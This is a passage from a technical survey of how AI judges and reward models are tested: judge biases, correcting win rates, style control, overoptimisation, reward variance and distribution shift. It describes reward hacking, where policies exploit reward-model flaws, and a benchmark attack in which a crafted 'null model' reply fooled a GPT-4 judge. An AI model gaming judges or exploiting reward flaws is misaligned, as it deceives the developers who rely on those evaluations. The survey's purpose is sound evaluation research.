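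Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't reveal a judge's order bias. Qwen 3 8B had the strongest preference for one position, yet gave nearly the same verdicts each time it judged the same pairs. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, found that judges favoured the first answer in all five languages it covered. In English, they chose whichever answer came first in both orders on 18.9% of comparisons, and whichever came second on 2.2%. The usual remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and count a tie when the verdict changes.

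Length bias is harder to measure because people often prefer longer answers too, so *PRIMEAPE* compared judges with people. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than people did, and Llama 3.3 70B by 9.9 points more, while two smaller models favoured them slightly less than people did. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that read both images and text more directly, by offering them an answer and a wordier version with the same meaning. Some judges strongly preferred the wordier version.

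Norman and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no correlation between answer length and verdict for any of their judges, which included GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. This is surprising because a judge that agrees with people should share some of their preference for longer answers. The result may reflect how they calculated the correlation, and they warn against generalising from it.

Judges may also favour their own answers, a bias that *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) calls self-preference. But a judge may choose its own answers often because they are better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. Human verdicts on the same pairs help separate the two explanations. If people choose the judge model's answers 60% of the time and the judge chooses them 68% of the time, the extra 8 points suggest self-preference. A judge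 can also favour a policy trained on text the judge produced, the problem that *Preference Leakage* is named after. Evaluators should therefore avoid a judge related to either system or to the source of the training labels.

Using several judges helps less when they tend to make the same errors. Three judges that are each right 80% of the time would reach a correct majority verdict about 90% of the time if their errors were independent. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

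A judge that often gets single comparisons wrong can still rank models well, because random errors average out. In July 2026 Arena began using a reward model trained on its votes to publish early scores for new models. In a test on models released after the training data ended, the reward model's ranking correlated above 0.98 with the ranking from human votes. It also picked the better of two models over 90% of the time when their ratings differed by more than 10 points. But errors that consistently favour one kind of answer don't average out, however many comparisons the evaluator runs.

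### Correcting for judge error

Even errors that favour neither system can distort a win rate. Suppose people prefer the policy's answer on 60% of prompts, and an AI judge agrees with them 80% of the time, whichever answer they prefer. Out of 100 prompts, the judge correctly gives the policy 48 of its 60 wins and wrongly gives it 8 of the baseline's 40, so the measured win rate is 56%.

Errors of this kind pull every win rate towards 50%. If the judge favours one side, the distortion can be much worse. Suppose the judge is right 90% of the time when the policy's answer is better but only 70% when the baseline's is, perhaps because it prefers longer answers and the policy writes them. A true win rate of 60% for the policy would then be measured as 66%, and a policy only as good as the baseline would appear to win 60% of the time.

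Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical testing to reverse the distortion:

corrected win rate = (measured win rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here q₁ is how often the judge is right when the policy's response is better, and q₀ is how often it is right when the baseline's is better. If both are 0.8, a measured win rate of 56% is corrected to (0.56 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 60%. To estimate q₁ and q₀, the evaluator has people judge a sample of the comparisons.

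Those estimates add uncertainty, which can cancel out the benefit of an AI judge. Suppose the judge has compared 5,000 pairs of answers and people have judged a random sample of 200 similar pairs. The table shows the 95% margin of error for a true win rate of 60%. The last row uses prediction-powered inference, which Lee and colleagues discuss as an alternative. The simplest form of this method takes the judge's overall result and adds the average of the human verdict minus the AI verdict on the sample.

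| Method | Judge right 80% of the time | Judge right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 human verdicts alone | ±6.8 points | ±6.8 points |
| Correction formula | ±9.5 points | ±3.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.3 points | ±3.4 points |

With the weaker judge, the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge's 5,000 verdicts than to correct them with the formula. The formula has an advantage when the human-labelled sample and the main test have different mixes of wins and losses. Lee and colleagues show that it remains unbiased in that case if the judge's two error rates are the same in both sets, whereas other methods may be biased.

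The correction becomes unreliable when the judge is barely better than chance. If the judge is right 55% of the time, the formula divides by 0.1, which multiplies any error in the measured win rate by ten. The correction also assumes that each comparison has a single human verdict, so it can't resolve disagreement between people.

When comparing two policies, evaluators may save money by estimating the judge's error rates on one policy and applying them to both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines the problem this creates. Suppose policy A beats the baseline 60% of the time, and the judge is right 80% of the time whether A wins or loses. Policy B wins only 55% of the time, but the judge favours its style and, as in the earlier example, correctly identifies 90% of its wins and 70% of its losses. B's measured win rate is then 63%. Correcting it with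 A's error rates raises it to 72%, so B appears to lead by 12 points even though it is the worse policy. To avoid this, evaluators need a separate human-labelled sample for each policy.

### Controlling for length and style

Evaluators can also try to remove the effect of length statistically. AlpacaEval, an automatic test with 805 prompts, uses a method from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) that fits a logistic regression to predict the judge's choice from the prompt, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. It then sets that difference to zero and recalculates the win rate. Suppose a policy wins 60% of comparisons, which is a log-odds of 0.41. If the length term contributes 0.20 of that, removing it leaves 0.21, which is a length-controlled win rate of 55%.

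AlpacaEval's length adjustment raised its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98, according to *RainbowPO* (2024). But the adjustment works only if each model gives both short and long answers, and *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) warns that AlpacaEval doesn't check this. If a policy always writes long answers, the regression has to extrapolate to estimate how its short ones would have done. The adjustment also doesn't remove every effect of length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% depending on the length it was told to aim for.

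Arena applies the same idea to human votes. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added terms for length, headings, bold text and lists to the Bradley–Terry regression. They divided each difference in length by the total length of both answers, so that 20 extra tokens matter more in a short answer than in a long one. Length had by far the largest effect. Controlling for style lowered GPT-4o-mini's rank and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

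Zilinskas and colleagues extended the method to vocabulary and sentence structure, using 127,092 French votes on 116 models. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, which would raise a 50% win rate to 52.6%. The same increase in vocabulary variety was associated with 16.8% higher odds. After all the adjustments, 36 models moved by at least ten ranks, and gpt-oss-120b fell by 48.

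It isn't clear that the adjusted ranking is better. A longer answer may be more complete, and headings may make it easier to use, so adjusting for length or formatting can remove real quality. Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with outside tests and found no evidence that the adjusted one measured capability better. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* notes that such controls change what the evaluator is measuring. The adjusted result describes which answers people would choose if the style were equal, rather than which answers they do choose.

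Adjusting for style is easier to justify with AI judges, because evaluators can compare their preferences with people's. If a judge rewards length more than people do, the excess is an error. If people also prefer longer answers, calling that preference a bias requires another standard, such as accuracy or how well the answer served them later. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing rankings with and without the adjustment, so readers can see how much the results depend on style.

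Length control also failed to stop a deliberate attempt to fool the judge. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, built a "null model" that gave the same uninformative reply to every prompt. They wrote the reply so that the judge, a 2023 version of GPT-4, would mix up the text of the test with the text of the answer. The null model won 76.9% of AlpacaEval comparisons, and length control raised that to 86.5% because the reply was short. The best verified score for a real model at the time was 57.5%.

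Replies that only praised themselves or asked to win had win rates under 1%, so the judge wasn't easily fooled by ordinary persuasion. The judge is also an old model, and its win rates can't be used to predict how current models would respond to the same trick. But neither a narrow confidence interval nor length control would have exposed the null model, while reading a few of its answers would have exposed it immediately. Evaluators should read a random sample of the policy's wins before they report its win rate. They should also test safety separately, since *Style Outweighs Substance* found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

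## Testing whether accuracy predicts the trained policy

A reward model's accuracy often predicts the trained policy's quality poorly, because an accuracy test uses a sample of ordinary responses, while training pushes the policy toward whatever the reward model scores highest. Developers would like accuracy to be a good predictor because they know it long before they have a trained policy for people to judge.

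Suppose a reward model's only mistake is giving the top score to the 1% of responses that contain a stock phrase. A random pair contains exactly one such response 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 1.98% of the time, so the reward model is about 98% accurate. But best-of-100 selection returns a response with the phrase whenever any of the hundred contains it, which happens 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% of the time.

Reinforcement learning can exploit the flaw more fully. If β is 0.1 and flawed responses score 1 point more than the rest, which all score about the same, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of a flawed response by exp(10), or about 22,000. It then uses the phrase in 99.6% of its answers, at a KL divergence of only 4.6.

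A low enough error rate guarantees a good result if optimisation is limited. Under best-of-16 selection, for example, a flaw in 0.01% of responses can affect at most 0.16% of the answers users see. But ordinary tests can't detect flaws this rare. Even a flaw in 0.1% of responses appears in only about two of every 1,000 random pairs, yet under best-of-1,000 selection, at least one candidate has the flaw 63% of the time.

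Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, call the resulting loss policy regret:

regret = (best − achieved) / (best − worst)

Each term is an average true reward, and "best" and "worst" refer to policies with the same limit on KL divergence. If the best such policy scores 4, the worst 0 and the trained policy 3, the regret is 25%. The definition draws on earlier theory, including a 2024 paper by Fluri, Lang and colleagues subtitled "Low training error does not guarantee low regret". Nobody can find the best policy for a large language model, so Wen and colleagues estimate the loss in true reward by training a second policy directly on the true reward with the same settings. If the starting policy scores 2, the second policy 4 and the tested policy 3, training against the imperfect reward model has achieved half the gain of training on the true reward.

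### Overoptimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurements of how true quality changes as optimisation continues. Human labels would have cost too much, so a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT project labelled 100,000 pairs of responses instead. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those pairs, optimised policies against the smaller models, and scored the resulting policies' outputs with the gold model. The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

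With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fit the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α sets the early gains and β, which is not the β of the KL penalty, sets how quickly overoptimisation reduces them. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, true quality under best-of-n peaks at a d of 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 and takes about 1,400 responses per prompt to reach. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it at n = 60,000, where it still held.

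Larger reward models had a lower β, and more training data helped once there were at least 2,000 comparisons. Weak evidence also suggested that two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs would hold up equally well under optimisation. That would support relying on held-out tests, but these reward models shared an architecture and a source of labels, so they were less likely to fail in different ways.

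The team found that a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, although they warned that this might depend on their settings. They also found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. A divergence that was safe under best-of-n therefore doesn't show when to stop a reinforcement learning run.

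Random noise in the reward model can't explain the fall. If each score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting high scores would partly select lucky noise, and the true gain would be smaller than the measured one, but it would never turn negative. Wen and colleagues use this model to work out what accuracy should imply. Their equations simplify to

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√s) / π

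where s is the share of the measured gain that is real. At 75% accuracy s is 50%, and at 90% it is about 90%. (This is accuracy against the true ranking. Disagreement between raters would lower the measured figure.) When they checked, some reward models fell well off the predicted curve. With one choice of true reward, heavy best-of-n selection did almost no harm, while with another, true quality declined under nearly every reward model, including ones of similar accuracy.

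Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when it no longer improves the answer. The researchers did not expect their policies to be able to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the formulas might not hold for policies that can.

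How far a developer can safely go also depends on how much preference data the reward model has seen. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the achievable gain that grows roughly as

√(min(ln M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds ln M, more optimisation can't help. Ten times as much data therefore justifies only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by just 40%.

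Their experiments varied M over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplying the labels. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in peak quality with noise-free labels and 95–96% with noisy ones. For the smallest reward models, however, ln M without the square root fitted about as well. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing responses and never trained a policy. Their largest selection, the best of 8,192 responses, has a KL divergence of about 8, which reinforcement learning can easily exceed.

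Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't use a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4 win rates replace the gold score. Correcting the training objective for length did not prevent win rates from declining.

### Reward variance

A reward model can also rank responses correctly but score them too similarly to train a policy well. Suppose a policy nearly always answers the egg question with five, six or seven minutes, and the reward model scores those answers 0.80, 0.81 and 0.79. If six is the best answer and seven is the worst, the ranking is perfect. But reinforcement learning raises a response's probability according to how far its reward exceeds the policy's average, and here the largest difference is 0.01, so training will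 hardly change the policy. A very low score for "twelve minutes" would not help, because the policy almost never writes that answer.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) express this in terms of reward variance, which measures how much rewards vary across the responses the policy is likely to write. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of this variance. Dividing the variance by 1,000 makes this lower bound ten times larger. The same bound applies to raising the true reward.

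They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to reach an improvement that training with a nearly always wrong one reaches quickly. This can happen when the inaccurate model scores one good response far above all the others, even if it ranks the rest badly. This second theorem assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible response. Both results assume exact gradients and very small training steps, so they show what can happen but not how often it does.

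Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model against several reward models, using ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the ground truth. Some of the reward models learned from pairs of responses the policy had generated, some from UltraFeedback pairs, and some from a mixture. The team made one more by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. The table shows four of the six reward models, after rescaling to make their variances comparable.

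| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM's order, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model raised true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. The negative correlation is largely due to the artificial model, which has perfect accuracy and the lowest variance. The average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with the gain.

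In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate and true quality did not rise to match. The best reward model also depended on the policy being trained. The advantage of a high-variance model may be temporary. When training continued long enough, true quality levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and sometimes fell. In best-of-n selection, however, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, because the method uses only the order of the scores.

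### Experiments with many reward models

Several teams have measured the relationship directly, by optimising policies against a range of reward models and comparing the results with each model's accuracy.

Wen and colleagues built ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct by flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model served in turn as the ground truth, with the other nine as imperfect proxies, which gave 90 pairs. The proxies' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation with policy quality of 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Reward models with similar accuracy still produced policies of quite different quality. The 90 pairs reuse the same ten reward models, so they provide much less information than 90 separate experiments would. Randomly flipped labels are also a less harmful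 kind of error than a consistent bias towards, say, long answers.

PPE comes from the only one of these studies in which people judged the trained policies. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested nine public reward models. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to generate 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, they paired the response each reward model scored highest with another of the 16, then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs. Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the nine trained policies and three unmodified Llama models, casting 12,190 votes.

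The reward models' accuracy on PPE's human preference pairs correlated at 0.77 with the policies' Arena ratings. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with those ratings, so picking a reward model from the top of that leaderboard would have been worse than picking one at random. Accuracy on PPE's questions with checkable answers predicted the ratings less well than accuracy on human preferences, presumably because Arena visitors don't always vote for the correct answer.

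With only nine reward models, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared a dozen measures across many prompt categories, and the highest of many noisy correlations tends to be too high. The policies' ratings ranged only from 1,172 to 1,216, a gap that corresponds to a 56% win rate, and each had a margin of error of about 10 points. Four of the nine policies rated slightly below the model they started from, though by less than the margin of error.

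For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues ran a selection test and a training test. In the selection test, 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 responses to questions from seven benchmarks. The models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their performance on this test. This estimate is much more precise than the PPE figure because it covers more models, although many of them were variants trained by the same team.

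The results were less encouraging when Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B with PPO and averaged the results on nine benchmarks. Very weak reward models produced weaker policies, but those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all produced policies about as good as an existing DPO version of Tulu. That version averaged 60.3, compared with 54.1 for the starting model. Within that range of RewardBench 2 scores, higher-scoring reward models did not produce visibly better policies.

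Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse and often failed to improve the policy. They were built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whereas the policy was a version of Tulu. Both descend from the Llama 3.1 8B base model, so even a reward model from the same family can be a poor match if its later training was different. Quality also fell when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

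### When accuracy hardly varies

Many newer reward models write out their reasons before choosing a response. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two of them, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, by using each to train Qwen3-8B. The two reward models had almost identical accuracy, at 74.7% and 74.1% on HelpSteer3, 88.5% and 87.9% on pairs from RewardBench 2, and 65.1% and 65.2% on PPE. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside benchmarks, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

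Lai and colleagues suspected that RRM-32B often reached the right verdict for a bad reason, such as choosing a sympathetic reply because it used bullet points. They had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair and check whether the reward model's reasons matched it. On HelpSteer3, the reasons did not match the reference in 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

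Across all the reward models tested, plain accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of only 0.37 with the trained policy's average benchmark score. The correlation was 0.38 for accuracy on RewardBench 2 and 0.22 for accuracy on PPE. When a verdict counted as correct only if both the choice and the reasons were right, the correlations were 0.92 to 0.96.

The contrast between the two correlations is uncertain. They appear to come from only seven reward models, which puts the 95% interval for 0.37 at roughly −0.5 to 0.9. They also depend heavily on RRM-32B. Without it, the published scores for the other six give a correlation of 0.81 between accuracy on HelpSteer3 and policy quality, and 0.90 for the stricter measure. RRM-32B should still be included, because an evaluator needs to catch reward models that have ordinary accuracy but produce disastrous policies. The results show only that checking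 the reasons would have caught one serious failure that accuracy missed. It would take more failures of this kind to establish how reliable the check is, and a written explanation may not reflect what determined a verdict.

### Harm-aware accuracy

Ordinary accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, but some of these errors barely affect training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that reinforcement learning generally raises the probability of responses that score above the policy's average. If a bad response scores higher than a good one but both are below that average, training will usually make both less likely.

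Their harm-aware accuracy therefore counts a pair as correct if

score of the rejected response < the larger of (score of the chosen response, policy's average score)

Suppose the policy's own responses to a prompt average 2 points. If a reward model gives the chosen response 0.5 and the rejected one 1, that is an error under ordinary accuracy but not under this rule. If it gives the chosen response 2.5 and the rejected one 3, that is an error under both measures.

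Shang and colleagues also show that a scoring error can help training. In one of their simulations, the best response is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and everything else −1. When the mediocre response starts out much more likely than the best one, a policy trained on these true values concentrates on the mediocre response and stalls there. A policy trained with the mediocre response wrongly scored at −1 moves straight to the best one.

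In the main experiment, the team trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters against each of 13 reward models, again using ArmoRM as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the rank correlation stayed below 0.4 for every version of accuracy they tried and was negative in some settings.

A reward model could get 100% on the new measure by scoring every test response below the policy's average, however badly it ranked them, so evaluators should report the measure alongside ordinary accuracy. Under the theory behind the measure, errors on improbable responses are harmless only for a limited amount of training. The longer the training, the rarer those responses must be for the guarantee to hold, so the 1% of responses with a stock phrase could still ruin a heavily optimised policy. Giving less weight to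 improbable responses also did not consistently improve the predictions.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Reward models | Optimisation | Measure of quality | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10, with flipped labels | Best-of-n | Another reward model | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10, with flipped labels | PPO | Another reward model | 0.61 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 public | DPO | Human votes | 0.77 |
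| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Seven benchmarks | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Nine benchmarks | Plateau, with some sharp drops |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 that give reasons | Reinforcement learning | Eight benchmarks | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 public | Reinforcement learning | Another reward model | Below 0.4 |

Part of the spread is a matter of which reward models each team chose. A study that includes very bad reward models will find that accuracy predicts quality, because almost any test can tell a broken reward model from a working one. The reward models in *R-Align* all scored between 73% and 76% on HelpSteer3. If a correlation is r across a wide range of accuracies, and a second study covers only a fraction u of that spread, the second study should find about

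r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

If r is 0.75 and u is 0.25, the correlation falls to 0.27. The two studies could therefore report different correlations even if the relationship between accuracy and quality were identical in both. The lower correlation is the relevant one for a developer choosing between several good reward models.

The method of optimisation matters too. Best-of-n selects from responses the original policy would write anyway, so a test on such responses covers most of what the reward model will have to score. In the PPE experiment, DPO used each reward model only once, to label a fixed set of responses, so the policy could not find and exploit more of the model's errors during training. PPO and similar algorithms repeatedly use the reward model to score new responses. Frick and colleagues say that their results may not hold for PPO, and it is a mistake to cite the 0.77 as evidence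 about reinforcement learning.

The studies also define a good policy differently. When another reward model provides the ground truth, its labels follow a single standard, unlike human labels. People can also prefer an answer that only looks right, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out this source of overoptimisation. Benchmarks with known answers avoid this problem, but they mostly measure mathematics, coding and following instructions. Training against a reward model could improve all three and still produce answers that people like less. Only the PPE ratings come from people, and they cover one 8-billion-parameter policy over six days.

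### Testing a reward model before relying on it

A developer can learn a good deal before a full training run, starting with several responses per prompt from the policy that the reward model will train. Wen and colleagues found that using five responses instead of two raised accuracy's rank correlation with policy quality from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n, and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. These gains are small, and when the researchers held the number of human comparisons fixed, the extra responses helped with best-of-n but made no clear difference with PPO. The better reason to collect the responses is that the evaluator needs samples from the policy to calculate reward variance and harm-aware accuracy.

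Next, the evaluator should look at the reward model's weakest domain, because a policy can exploit a weakness in one kind of prompt even if average accuracy is high. In the PPE experiment, ranking reward models by accuracy in their weaker categories raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.77 to 0.80. Nine reward models are too few to show that such a small improvement is real, but the reasoning is sound. However, the lowest of several scores partly reflects chance. If a reward model has a true accuracy of 75% in each of six domains, and the test has 100 pairs per domain, its lowest score will be about 69.5% on average. Weakest-domain scores are comparable only between reward models tested on the same pairs.

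A best-of-n curve then tests the reward model under mild optimisation. The evaluator collects N responses to each prompt, establishes how good each one is, and plots the quality of the reward model's favourite as n grows. There is no need to draw fresh samples for every n. If the responses are sorted from the lowest reward to the highest, the probability that response number i wins in a random group of n is

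C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With four responses and n = 2, the top response wins half the time, the second a third of the time, the third a sixth of the time, and the last never. Averaging quality with these weights gives the whole curve from one set of responses.

If the curve falls while the reward keeps rising, the reward model is already being overoptimised. Frick and colleagues plotted these curves with 32 responses per prompt and found that many reward models got worse at choosing working programs as n increased. A curve that keeps rising is only weakly reassuring, because best-of-32 sampling has a KL divergence of just 2.5 nats from the base policy.

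The last step is a small training run, since no test that uses less compute reproduces the way a policy searches for errors. *EnGRICH* (2026) is a good template. It trained one policy per reward model for 100 steps on questions from HelpSteer3, keeping the starting policy, prompts and settings the same so that only the reward model differed. It then scored the policies with evaluators unconnected to the reward models. A comparison this short favours reward models that improve the policy quickly, so at least one run should continue well past the planned stopping point to find where quality begins to fall. Repeating each run with different random seeds shows how much of the difference between reward models is due to chance.

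People who did not label any of the training data should compare the policy's answers at several stages with the reference model's answers. With 500 comparisons at each of five stages, the test can detect a large decline but not a slight one. The same judgements show how often the reward model agrees with people about the new policy's answers, which may be much less often than it did about the old ones. Once the developer has chosen the stage with the highest win rate, the evaluator should measure that stage's win rate again on fresh prompts and report the second figure, because choosing the best of five results inflates the first figure.

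## Testing outside the training distribution

A held-out split from the training source shows whether a scorer has only memorised its training pairs and how well it fits that source. It doesn't show whether the scorer will work on data from other sources, because any quirk of the training source appears in both the training and test pairs.

Suppose annotators in one dataset chose the longer response 75% of the time. A scorer that always ranks the longer response higher is 75% accurate on held-out pairs from that dataset, and testing it on more of those pairs won't reveal the flaw. On a service where people choose the shorter response 60% of the time, the same scorer is only 40% accurate. This kind of difference between test data and real use is called distribution shift. A scorer transfers if it stays accurate despite the shift.

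Even a test set that matches real use can hide a failure in its average. Suppose 98% of a service's prompts are everyday questions, on which a reward model is 75% accurate. The other 2% are high-stakes questions, such as ones about drug doses, on which it does no better than guessing. Its overall accuracy is

0.98 × 75% + 0.02 × 50% = 74.5%

Suppose a reward model picks the response people prefer in 75% of everyday pairs but only 50% of high-stakes pairs, which make up 2% of the total. Its average accuracy would be 74.5%. A random test of 1,000 pairs has a margin of error of about 2.7 points, so the half-point drop would be too small for the test to detect reliably. Even if the model got every high-stakes pair wrong, the average would still be 73.5%. The test would contain only about 20 high-stakes pairs, too few to reliably distinguish 50% accuracy from 70%. Yet if a high-stakes mistake,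 such as a wrong drug dose, does 100 times as much harm as an everyday mistake, high-stakes prompts account for about 80% of the expected harm.

### Prompts, responses, users and tasks

Prompt shift occurs when the questions change, as when a reward model trained on questions about cooking scores answers about tax. In response shift, the questions stay the same but a different writer answers them. Preference training always causes some response shift, because annotators compared text from earlier models and training moves the policy away from that text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the resulting difference between a reward model's accuracy in predicting preferences on its training data and on the optimised policy's responses. Overoptimisation occurs when the policy exploits that gap.

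The right response can change when the users change. Experienced cooks may like "Six minutes from when the water boils", while beginners may want to know how to tell that the water is boiling. The old labels don't show what the new users want, so the evaluator needs to collect new labels from them.

Task shift occurs when the policy has to do a task it wasn't trained on, such as editing files or sending messages after training on conversations. Comparisons of written answers are weak evidence about which actions it will take.

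Prompts and responses usually change together when a developer moves to a new dataset. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of each change separately, comparing the implicit rewards of DPO policies with ordinary reward models. For prompt shift, they trained both on comparisons of Reddit summaries and tested them on news summaries that the same labellers had compared. For response shift, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts, had two versions of Llama 3 8B write new answers, and used GPT-4 to compare those answers. The implicit rewards were less accurate in both tests.

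Testing on a held-out split did not reveal this. In a broader experiment with models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, ordinary reward models beat implicit rewards in 52% of runs on held-out pairs from the training source, which is close to chance, but in 95% of runs on other datasets. Under distribution shift, the implicit rewards were 3 points less accurate on average and 7 points less accurate at worst.

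The difference also affected later training. Lin and colleagues used each kind of scorer to label data for two more rounds of DPO on a 2-billion-parameter model. The model's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the ordinary reward model, but only to 11.1% with the implicit reward. These models are small and old, but the experiment shows that two scorers can perform equally well on a held-out split and still produce different policies.

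A reward model's accuracy may drop on a new dataset partly because that dataset's labels are harder to predict, for example if its annotators disagree more. Suppose a model trained on dataset A gets 76% on held-out pairs from A and 64% on pairs from dataset B. If the same model trained on B instead gets 66% on held-out pairs from B, then about 10 points of the 12-point drop come from B's labels being harder to predict, and about 2 come from training on a different dataset.

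*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* addresses this problem by comparing two reward models on the same new pairs. In each experiment, a small reward model labels the training data for a larger one, and the researchers measure how far the larger model outperforms its teacher. One 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 prompts beat its teacher by 0.3 points on held-out HelpSteer3 pairs and by 4.7 points on UltraFeedback, but trailed it by 2.6 points on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. A developer who tested on only one of the new datasets could have concluded either that the gain transfers or that it doesn't, so it's worth testing on several.

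### Rewording and style

The easiest way to test outside the training distribution is to change the wording of existing pairs without changing which response is better. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters RewardBench pairs in 28 ways. Some changes are ordinary, such as paraphrases and typing errors, while others are meant to mislead, such as adding the comment "bad" after every line of correct code.

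In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the format of the answer reveals which solution is correct. Swapping the formats could cut a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, which means that much of its apparent skill at mathematics came from recognising the box around the answer.

Wu and colleagues also trained two reward models of their own, one with standard training and the other with additional training to give paraphrases similar scores.

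| RewardBench category | Standard, original pairs | Standard, altered pairs | Paraphrase-trained, original pairs | Paraphrase-trained, altered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The standard model does better than the paraphrase-trained model in all four categories on the original pairs, but worse in three of them on the altered pairs. A developer who chose by RewardBench score would have picked the more fragile model. The paraphrase-trained model was also more useful for improving a policy's answers. Answers produced using it won up to 59% of comparisons with those produced using the standard model.

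The drops for altered pairs include the misleading changes, so they overstate how much accuracy a reward model would lose in ordinary use. Paraphrasing alone lowered the standard model's accuracy by 5 points in chat and 12 in safety. But a drop in accuracy can understate how inconsistent a scorer is. If rewording 1,000 pairs makes 100 correct verdicts wrong and 50 wrong verdicts correct, accuracy falls by 5 points, although the verdict has changed on 15% of pairs. Evaluators should report both the drop in accuracy and the share of verdicts that changed.

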